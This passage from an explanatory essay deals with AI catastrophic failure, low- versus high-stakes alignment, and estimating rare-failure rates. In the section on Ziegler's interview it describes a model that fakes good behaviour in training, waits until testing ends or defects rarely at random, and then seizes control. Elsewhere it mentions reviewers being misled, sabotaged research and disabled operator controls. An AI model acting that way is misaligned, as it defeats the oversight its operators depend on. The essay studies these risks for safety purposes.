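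### Organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's flight deck, aircraft land within metres of fuel, weapons and people, and much of the crew is young and changes often. By Perrow's criteria, carriers should have frequent disasters.

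The researchers found that these organisations put safety first, trained constantly and had people check one another's work. They normally followed the chain of command, but in an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also took small errors seriously and rewarded people for reporting them.

This research fits some of the details of the two cases. In 1983 a duty officer judged the alarm for himself and told his superiors what he thought. The operators in FirstEnergy's control room did not treat a series of odd phone calls as a sign that their own screens might be wrong.

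Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons, which he considered a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had every reason to be careful. He found many more close calls than he had expected, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. None of the close calls ended in a nuclear war, but on its own that is weak evidence for the high-reliability view. If the chance of an accidental war were 1% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of 75 years without one.

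The Berkeley researchers did not claim that any organisation could achieve this record, and their conditions are demanding. An aircraft carrier's crew can learn from thousands of landings, while the staff of an early-warning centre have never had a real attack to learn from. Podvig adds that secrecy makes it hard for nuclear organisations to learn from one another's mistakes. A company that introduces an AI controller has a similar problem at first, because its staff don't yet know what the controller's mistakes look like. They may also lose practice at the work the AI has taken over.

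The evidence from carriers is encouraging about what people can do after years of training and many recoverable errors, but less so about a new system whose first serious error might be irreparable.

### A sufficient cause or only a trigger?

Strictly speaking, no error is enough by itself to cause mass harm, because other conditions always have to hold too. The philosopher J. L. Mackie discussed this kind of cause in 1965. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. The short circuit alone was not sufficient, because the fire also required something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Nor was a short circuit necessary for a fire, since a dropped candle could have started one.

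Whether one error causes mass harm depends on how many of the other conditions are already in place when it occurs. On the day of the blackout, northern Ohio could have lost one more power line at noon without much trouble, but by 4:05 p.m. the same kind of fault was disastrous. The people in the control room did not know this had changed.

One error can cause mass harm, but only in a deployment where people have removed the other barriers, never built them, or let them fail unnoticed. In the Soviet system of 1983, a sensor error alone was far from enough to cause such harm. It would come much closer in a force that launched on warning and relied on its computers. When a weapon has a wrong target and a hurried reviewer, almost every other condition for harm is already met.

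Whether an AI's errors would be sufficient causes of harm or only triggers makes little difference to the expected harm from deploying it. If an AI at a chemical plant makes ten dangerous errors a year, and the automatic valve that normally stops each one is out of order 1% of the time, at random, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that an error gets through. The AI would only have triggered the release, and the broken valve would also be to blame, but that doesn't reduce the risk to people living next to the plant. California's legal definition doesn't require a sufficient cause either. It requires only that a model would "contribute materially" to the incident.

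The distinction matters when deciding what to repair. If the AI's error is only a trigger, the plant's owner can reduce the danger by maintaining the valve, even if nobody knows how to make the AI more reliable. The owner can also test the valve directly, which is much easier than finding an AI error that occurs once in a million decisions. The owner can't do either if the remaining barriers belong to someone else. FirstEnergy could have inspected its own trees and alarm, but it had no control over whether the regional coordinator's model was running.

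It also matters whether the error is random. A random error has only a 1% chance of happening while the valve is out of order, but that would offer almost no protection against an attacker, or a system that keeps pursuing a harmful goal, because either could wait for a day when the valve was out of order.

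## Is the setting high-stakes or low-stakes?

A shop's chatbot that gives customers the wrong opening hours is in what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, because the error is only an annoyance and the shop can correct it overnight. An AI that can override the shutdown valve at a chemical plant is in a high-stakes setting, because a wrong override may do its worst damage before anyone knows that the AI needs correcting. Almost by definition, a single incoherent failure cannot be catastrophic in a low-stakes setting, so much of the dispute is about whether a given deployment is low-stakes.

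### How retraining repairs errors

When Christiano writes in *Low stakes alignment* that only average behaviour over long periods matters, he means periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. He also sets the demanding condition that the world's AI systems must not be able to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people, because if they could, nobody could retrain them in time.

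Developers normally have to worry about *distributional shift*, when a system receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, a model trained to read road signs from summer photographs may misread them in snow. If each misreading does little harm, the developer doesn't have to foresee this problem. The model will do badly until the developer adds snowy photographs to the training data, and then the errors will become rarer.

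Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome if the system behaves well afterwards. Let *k* be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Over *T* decisions, the aim is to do worse than an aligned system by no more than roughly

ρ × *k* × √*T*.

Suppose that no decision can cost more than $10 and that retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the formula gives a loss of $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it gives $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The formula leaves out a constant, so these figures show how the loss grows, not its exact size. The total keeps rising, but the average falls towards zero. If one decision could cost $1 billion, the average would still fall eventually, but the first bad decision could bankrupt a company before then.

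The product ρ*k* is the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it, and it can be large even when ρ, the damage each decision can do, is small. Knight Capital lost only about $115 on average on each mistaken trade, but it made 4 million of them. An operator can lower the stakes by limiting the damage each decision can do, by correcting errors sooner, or both.

To justify the formula, Christiano starts with a run in which every decision is good and swaps in the system's actual decisions one at a time. Each swap adds at most ρ to the loss, and the total loss is the sum of these additions. Mathematicians have proved that a common training method keeps such sums small for convex problems, a simple class that doesn't include neural networks. Christiano expects a similar result to hold for neural networks and knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted it, but this part of the argument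 is unproven.

### What retraining leaves unsolved

Retraining works only if developers can tell good decisions from bad ones. If a model writes reports that please its reviewers but mislead them, retraining it on the reviewers' scores will make it more misleading. The remaining problem is therefore to find a good objective, and Christiano chose the low-stakes setting to study that problem separately. One commenter on his essay later declared low-stakes alignment solved, citing progress in existing techniques, but gave no measurements.

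Christiano thinks the world can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. He imagines a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand the steps, because the situation would get worse even though each decision did little harm.

Sceptics of AI takeover are right that a gradual loss of control takes many actions, but people will notice and respond only if they can recognise the combined effect of those actions. A low-stakes setting protects better against incoherent failures than against a gradual takeover, because nothing steers incoherent failures toward one large change and developers can usually see that they are errors.

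### Hard oversight and high stakes

Daniel Ziegler, who led a team at the safety research group Redwood Research, gives a related account in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He divides the alignment problem into two parts, crediting Christiano.

Part of the problem is that oversight is hard. Filan imagines that Amazon hires a robot as its chief executive. The company wants to reward the robot for decisions that raise long-run profit, but nobody can confidently say which decisions those are. People want powerful AI partly because it could do things they can't, and they may also be unable to judge whether it has done them well.

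The other part is that the stakes are high. Suppose a company has a perfect way to score its robot executive's decisions, but each score takes fifty experts a week to produce. The company could afford this during training, but not for every email the robot sends afterwards. The robot would then have to act correctly without being checked, and in some settings a few wrong actions would do irreparable harm. Ziegler wants the chance of takeover to be as close to zero as possible, but thinks a low rate of more recoverable failures might be acceptable.

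Filan asked whether sudden betrayal, in which a system learns to behave well in training and then seizes control once it can, is a high-stakes or low-stakes problem. Ziegler answered that it is mainly high-stakes but partly both. A system could score perfectly throughout training and still turn on its operators later. Poor oversight makes this more likely because a system can then pursue another goal during training and fool whoever is checking.

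Such a system could wait for a clear sign that testing was over. It could also act at random, so rarely that testers would probably never see it but often enough that it would happen somewhere in widespread use.

Filan suggested that the system could also steer events toward a situation its training never covered and fail there. Ziegler would count the steering as the failure and expects oversight to catch it. This definition is reasonable, but it moves much of the high-stakes problem back into oversight, which he also considers unsolved. His team's attempt to train a very reliable filter for violent text gave results he found a little disappointing.

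### Stakes and coherence are separate questions

Ziegler's answer puts a planned betrayal in the same category as a senseless slip, because both can do unacceptable harm in a few actions. Whether a setting is high-stakes depends on what an action can do there and how fast people can correct it. Whether a failure is coherent depends on what the system was doing when it failed. All four combinations are possible:

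| | Incoherent failure | Sustained goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes setting | A chatbot occasionally gives the wrong opening hours | A shopping assistant steers thousands of customers toward dearer products, a few cents at a time |
| High-stakes setting | A controller misreads one sensor and releases a toxic gas | A system behaves well for months, then disables its operators' controls |

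It is fairer to compare the chatbot with the gas controller than with the system that betrays its operators. Neither the chatbot nor the gas controller has a plan, and the difference in harm between them comes entirely from the setting. The other comparison makes coherence look like the source of the danger.

The same model can also move from one row to the other. A coding agent that works on a copy of a database is in a low-stakes setting. If a developer gives it the password to the live database and the only backups, it is in a high-stakes setting.

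### Showing that a setting is low-stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that depends on Christiano's distinction. It covers a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

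The proposed setting limits what the agent can do. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Developers train the agent through debates in which AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and continue this training while the agent is in use. The aim is to keep the share of wrong actions below a limit ε.

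The developers must then show that errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. Because Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the training signal fails, they treat the errors as if a highly capable adversary had chosen them, rather than as random, and ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are wrong, which gives an adversary ten bad actions to use. That error rate is tolerable if the adversary needs fifty bad actions to cause a catastrophe, but far too high if it needs only one. Coherence matters most between these extremes, where ten errors would be harmless if scattered but dangerous if coordinated. When one action is enough, the errors don't need to be coordinated, although a random error would still have to be a harmful one.

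In a high-stakes setting, developers can't rely on the argument that continued training keeps the error rate low, because the retraining would come after the harm. They would need evidence in advance that the system won't behave differently once it is in use, which Buhl and colleagues consider much harder to defend. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case even for the low-stakes version, because it depends on unsolved research problems.

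### Learning when one failure is too many

Christiano tried to describe the high-stakes problem five years before his low-stakes essay. His *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), first posted in May 2016, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian.

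An agent in this model goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript*, which records everything the agent observed and did. During training, the developer can show any transcript to an *oracle*, such as a quality-control analyst, who decides whether it is catastrophic. The transcript can be invented, so the car's developer can ask about a crash that never happened and start training before the car drives on a road.

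The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to handle them. Once the agent is acting in the world, nobody has time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript means the whole attempt has failed.

Christiano measures performance by the chance of a catastrophe and by the total reward if none occurs. Developers need both measures, since a car that never leaves the garage avoids catastrophe but gets no reward.

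With unlimited access to the oracle, the developer could solve the problem by brute force. Before each episode, they would run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found no more. Christiano argues that a competent learner would eventually stop failing. But if the environment can do one of two things at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences to check. A practical method has to search for the dangerous ones, for example by training a second AI to find them, and Christiano did not think this would be enough by itself.

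*Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, shows how much a good guess about which inputs are dangerous could help. The learner first gets a practice phase in which catastrophic choices are acceptable, because they are simulated or people review them without carrying them out. It practises on inputs that it suspects are risky. If a dangerous input makes up one in a million ordinary cases but one in a hundred of the suspected ones, the learner will meet it about 10,000 times as often in practice. According to the post, the requirements are hard to meet, because the guess has to be at least partly right about every kind of danger and practice must be harmless, which it wouldn't be if the AI could escape the simulation.

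### Shah's objection

Christiano assumes that some way of behaving never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle's verdict depends only on outcomes, then no agent is safe, because some environment will produce a terrible outcome regardless of what the agent does.

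Shah therefore thought that the model must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well as the results. A commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's oracle already sees the agent's actions and condemns only bad decisions. Shah knew this but wanted to know how such an oracle would work in practice. He also pointed out that judging decisions weakens the aim from never letting a catastrophe happen to avoiding those the agent could have foreseen. rmoehn eventually agreed that the post should have said so.

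Shah's point limits what an operator can reasonably promise. Even if an AI controller at a chemical plant never made a decision anyone could fault, the plant could still release gas because a pipe had corroded unseen, so it would still need its other safeguards.

Shah also doubted at first that developers needed to train specifically against catastrophes. He thought even a fairly weak AI would know enough to avoid them if it was *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it tries to help its operators and lets them correct it. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that without guarantees about the worst case, an agent might only look corrigible during training. Shah accepted this. Even real corrigibility would not rule out incoherent failures, since a system that means well can still make mistakes.

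### Multiplying the chances of survival

Christiano left the design of practical algorithms open. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) looks for conditions under which an algorithm can provably avoid catastrophe while it learns. It counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a car crash.

In each round of their model, an agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If the payoffs in two rounds are 0.99 and 0.9, the agent has an 89.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe in both.

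Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. An agent with 99 perfect rounds and one payoff of zero scores 99 out of 100 when payoffs are added, but zero when they are multiplied, because it is certain to have caused a catastrophe.

The agent never sees its payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely knows there was no crash but not how likely one was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor.

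*Regret* measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent with probability 95%, the regret is four percentage points. In standard theory, the usual requirement is only that average regret per decision go to zero as the number of decisions grows, but Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero.

To see the difference, suppose that the mentor is perfectly safe and that an agent planning to make *T* decisions has the same small chance of catastrophe at each one. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe:

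| Chance per decision | *T* = 100 | *T* = 10,000 | *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√*T* | over 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/*T* | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1/*T*^1.5 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The chance per decision goes to zero in every row, but the total goes to zero only in the last row. The total can fall with *T* because an agent that expects to make more decisions can be more cautious from the beginning, not because risk disappears as the agent keeps working.

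### Why occasional advice may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues want an agent that becomes self-sufficient, meaning that the share of decisions on which it asks a mentor for help goes to zero. They first prove that, in the worst case, any such agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one.

The proof uses a situation like a dial with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average risk of one in 40,000. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so asking about one section teaches the agent nothing about the others.

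If the agent makes a million decisions spread evenly over the dial and has asked about 1,000 sections, it must guess in the other 9,000. It then chooses the riskier action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. No single decision is very dangerous, but the risks add up because the agent has no way to learn which actions are safe.

The theorem shows that, without further assumptions, a safe mentor and occasional advice aren't enough in the worst case. Real tasks usually have patterns, so the theorem doesn't show that every learning system will end in disaster.

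### When the guarantee becomes possible

The same researchers prove a positive result under three assumptions.

- There is a mentor whom the agent can ask at any time. The guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is careless. If no almost-always-safe mentor exists for some use of AI, the researchers suggest that it may be better to avoid that use.
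- Advice carries over to similar cases, which they call *local generalization*. If the mentor's action was safe for one input, it must be almost as safe for a nearby one. Formally, using the advice for input *x*′ at input *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between them, for some constant *L*.
- The mentor's way of acting belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn.

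Learning theorists measure "simple enough" in several ways, including the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the set of all rules of the form "call a doctor if the temperature is above *X*" has a VC dimension of 1. For any one temperature, some of these rules lead to a call and others don't, but no rule leads to a call at the lower of two temperatures and not at the higher. The patternless dial has a VC dimension of 10,000, one for each section.

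A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. If an opponent can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, to be finite. The temperature rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent could keep choosing temperatures on which the remaining rules disagree.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers to occasional random questions, which limits how often the agent errs. It also asks for help when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended for any sufficiently similar earlier input, which limits how dangerous any error can be. As the number of decisions grows, both the total regret and the share of decisions that need help go to zero.

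### Actions with permanent effects

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of inputs, but in practice a bad decision can also put the agent in a worse position for every later decision. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to such cases and also requires the agent to do useful work.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, without knowing which is which. It can't try both, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without some outside information.

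Some earlier work avoids this problem by comparing the agent only with what anyone could achieve from its current position. An agent that has gone to Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining options are equally bad. The 2025 paper instead runs the mentor separately from the same starting point, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has very high regret.

The researchers begin the proof with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every decision, and convert it into one that learns only when it asks. They then add the rule about asking for help in unfamiliar situations, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, they show that any algorithm with this guarantee will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. If an algorithm's total regret about catastrophe is 0.001 over 10,000 decisions, it is expected to lose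 at most about ten decisions' worth of reward.

The result is a theoretical advance, but Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to tell how similar two situations are, which remains a major open problem. It also needs a great deal of help when situations differ in many respects. If *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and *T* is the number of decisions, the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Ignoring constants, an agent making a million decisions would ask for help on about 3% of them with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred.

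A mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always has a payoff of zero. Acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Their algorithm acts only on fairly familiar inputs and stops acting where its experience already shows harm. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs all come from the same distribution.

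Caution has a limit here too, because an agent that does nothing doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. If it meets only very unfamiliar inputs, it can't safely discover which actions would help. The model also requires inaction to be safe, which may be true of an AI that recommends share purchases but not of one that steers a car at speed.

### What the guarantees assume

Standard learning guarantees assume that no single mistake does too much harm. Some theories assume that losses are bounded, some that the agent is reset after each attempt, and some that it can always return to an earlier state. Liaw and Plaut find such assumptions in nearly all the theory of sequential decisions. The guarantees are sound where the assumptions hold, but an operator can't use them to argue that an AI will safely learn from its mistakes at a chemical plant, where a single mistake could be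 catastrophic.

Sohl-Dickstein's argument that incoherent systems give warning holds only if the early failures happen in tests or do little harm. If the first failure of a certain kind does irreparable harm, there may be no earlier warning.

The learners in these models have no hidden goal, and cause catastrophes only because they haven't learned which actions are dangerous. But the models assume that some available action could do irreparable harm, and they are not evidence that one error could produce a takeover.

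Even the positive results don't cover some of the failures at issue in this dispute. The algorithms ask for help only when a situation is unfamiliar, so they wouldn't ask before taking a senseless action in a familiar one. The agent that deleted a professor's syllabus, for example, was only renumbering pages. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making a dangerous input look routine.

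## How likely is one catastrophic error over many decisions?

Few real deployments meet the conditions for a guarantee against catastrophe, so an operator usually has to estimate the risk. The estimate depends on the chance that any one action is a catastrophic error and on how many actions the system will take.

Call the chance for one action *q*. The system gets through that action safely with probability 1 − *q*. If all its actions are equally risky and independent, it gets through *N* of them with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

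1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and one wrong action in 10,000 is catastrophic. Then *q*, the chance that any given action is catastrophic, is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. Over a million actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A thousand copies that each act once a minute would take a million actions in less than 17 hours.

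The chance of at least one error rises with the number of decisions. This makes a 500-step takeover plan hard to finish, but it weakens the sceptics' case when a single error can cause the catastrophe directly.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for harmful chatbot answers but puts the chance of at least one at about 100%. That figure is the average number of harmful answers per million, which is one. Some batches of a million contain two or more and 37% contain none, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

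| Chance of catastrophe per action | 10,000 actions | 1 million actions | 100 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Real actions vary in risk. If action *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of causing a catastrophe, the total chance of a catastrophe becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p_N*). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this formula to chatbot queries. If 999,000 of a million actions each carry a risk of one in a billion and the other 1,000 each carry a risk of one in 1,000, the total is still about 63%, but nearly all of it comes from 0.1% of the actions. Someone who checked 500 actions at random would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones.

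### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a system goes through *n* independent trials without a catastrophe. The chance of such a clean test is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is lower the larger *q* is. To find the value of *q* at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke, set

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. If the true risk were higher than that, at least 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound.

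After a million clean trials, the bound is three in a million. A system with that level of risk would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in its next million actions. The true risk may be far lower, because 3/*n* is only the highest value that fits the evidence reasonably well. A less pessimistic method, which starts by treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, still gives about a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next million actions.

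To keep the total risk below 1% over a million actions, *q* has to be below about one in 100 million. Showing this takes about 300 million trials without a failure, which would last nine and a half years at one per second. If one trial fails, about 470 million are needed. The trials also have to resemble the system's real work, with a harmless stand-in for the catastrophe, such as deleting a copy of the database.

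Measuring the two parts of *q* separately does not reduce the number of actions an operator has to test. An error rate of 1% is easy to measure, since 10,000 actions would produce about 100 errors. But to show that no more than one error in 10,000 is catastrophic, the operator needs about 30,000 errors that all turn out to be harmless. At an error rate of 1%, that takes three million actions, the same number the 3/*n* rule requires for a *q* of one in a million.

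The evidence also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that a change to the model, its prompt or its tools may invalidate earlier results, so the operator has to retest whatever the change affects. Companies now replace their models several times a year, so a model would probably be replaced long before a nine-year test ended.

### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

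Small tests miss rare failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small language models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the second figure. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But it flagged only 18% of the requests when Olmo-3-7B answered them, which suggests that its error rate was lower.

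Importance sampling can estimate such rates with fewer runs. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular bad answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 100 of the copy's 500 answers are bad and all have this weight, the estimate for the original model is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that this method could match plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that it could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

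A more recent version of the method, from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), handles much rarer events. It trains the altered copy to produce the event, and was tested on events as rare as one in a billion. For events that rare, plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to reduce the typical error to 10%. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, averaged over the events. Each estimate used only 128 samples, though training the copy took another 38,400.

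An error of that size matters near a safety threshold. If the estimate is one in 100 million but the true rate is 16 times as high, the risk over a million actions is 15% rather than 1%. The models were also tiny by current standards, and most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment. The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities another way. It would be much harder to check an estimate of how likely an agent is to delete a live database. The altered copy may also learn only some of the ways a failure can happen, in which case the estimate will tend to be too low and the samples may give no sign of it.

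Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous inputs in a test. They calculate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, take the ten highest probabilities, and fit a line to predict the highest probability among many more queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the original test. In most of the misuse experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, and the forecasts for the most dangerous query were too low about a third of the time.

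Developers can also test a new model on real conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with what happened after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten.

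OpenAI has also simulated agents' work, using a second model to imitate the tools so that no live system is at risk. But the company doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If catastrophic errors happened at that rate, at least one would be 99% likely over a million messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million.

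These methods are very useful for failures that are merely uncommon, but none yet gives an operator a reliable estimate of *q* for a commercial agent when *q* is around one in 100 million.

### Attackers look for the bad input

Even a good estimate of *q* applies only to ordinary use. If a model fails on only one input in a trillion, ordinary users will probably never send that input, but an attacker who has found it can send it deliberately, so *q* is then close to 1.

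Finding such an input may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous of 25 versions. Plain sampling supported the estimates for the most dangerous rewordings, but the one-in-a-million figure is too small to confirm that way. At 19%, an attacker who asked ten times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

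Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and they don't study attackers who adapt to the model. A forecast based on ordinary traffic can therefore be accurate for accidents but far too low for attacks.

### Copies share the same fault

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model have the same weak spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities as if they were independent.

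Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of failing today. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail, but only about one chance in nine million that ten or more will. If they all share one fault and meet the same trigger, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but a failure would involve all 1,000 copies. The formula then overstates how likely a failure is and does not measure how large it could be. Independent failures are worse if a single one can kill someone, but if the harm becomes severe only when many copies fail at once, a shared fault is worse.

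Waymo's driverless taxis have a low average crash rate and have also had faults that affected the whole fleet. Waymo reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused serious injury or death.

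These are the company's own figures, but an outside analysis supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or one every 780,000 miles.

In June 2026, however, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo issued two more recalls in November, days after California barred its cars from the state's freeways (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). These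 covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, which had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

A car that drives into an empty construction zone and leaves without hitting anything does not add to the crash rate. Thirteen such errors would also be few over 270 million miles. But if an earthquake cut power to San Francisco's traffic lights and police directed traffic instead, many of the cars could misread the officers' signals in the same way within the same hour. Human drivers also misread police signals, but not all in the same way. The average crash rate can't be used to predict such an event, because nothing like it happened during the miles used to calculate that rate.

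A single software update can remove a shared fault from every car, provided the update works. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator is examining whether an earlier recall update stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the whole fleet had the fix. Waymo reported no collisions in that recall.

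### Dangerous actions are not typical actions

Multiplying an overall error rate by the total number of actions can also overstate the risk. Most of what an agent does, such as reading a file or running a search, can't cause a catastrophe however badly it goes. The few actions that could are often the ones people check.

Suppose only 100 of an agent's million actions could destroy live data, the agent gets 1% of these wrong, and a person who must approve them catches nine in ten errors. Each of the 100 actions then has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster is a little under 10%. Without the approval step, it would be 63%.

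The overall error rate can also understate the risk. An agent may be worse at rare and dangerous actions because it has had less practice at them. If it gets 5% of the 100 dangerous actions wrong, the total risk is 39% even with the approval step. The overall error rate would hardly change, because those actions are only 0.01% of the million. An operator should therefore list the dangerous actions and measure the error rate on those alone.

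Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that how reliable an agent must be should depend on whether a human reviews its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant when someone checks its output, but they consider it unacceptable if it acts alone.

### How reliable agents are in tests

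Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it can tell its likely failures from its successes.
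- *Safety* is how often it breaks the rules and how much harm this does.

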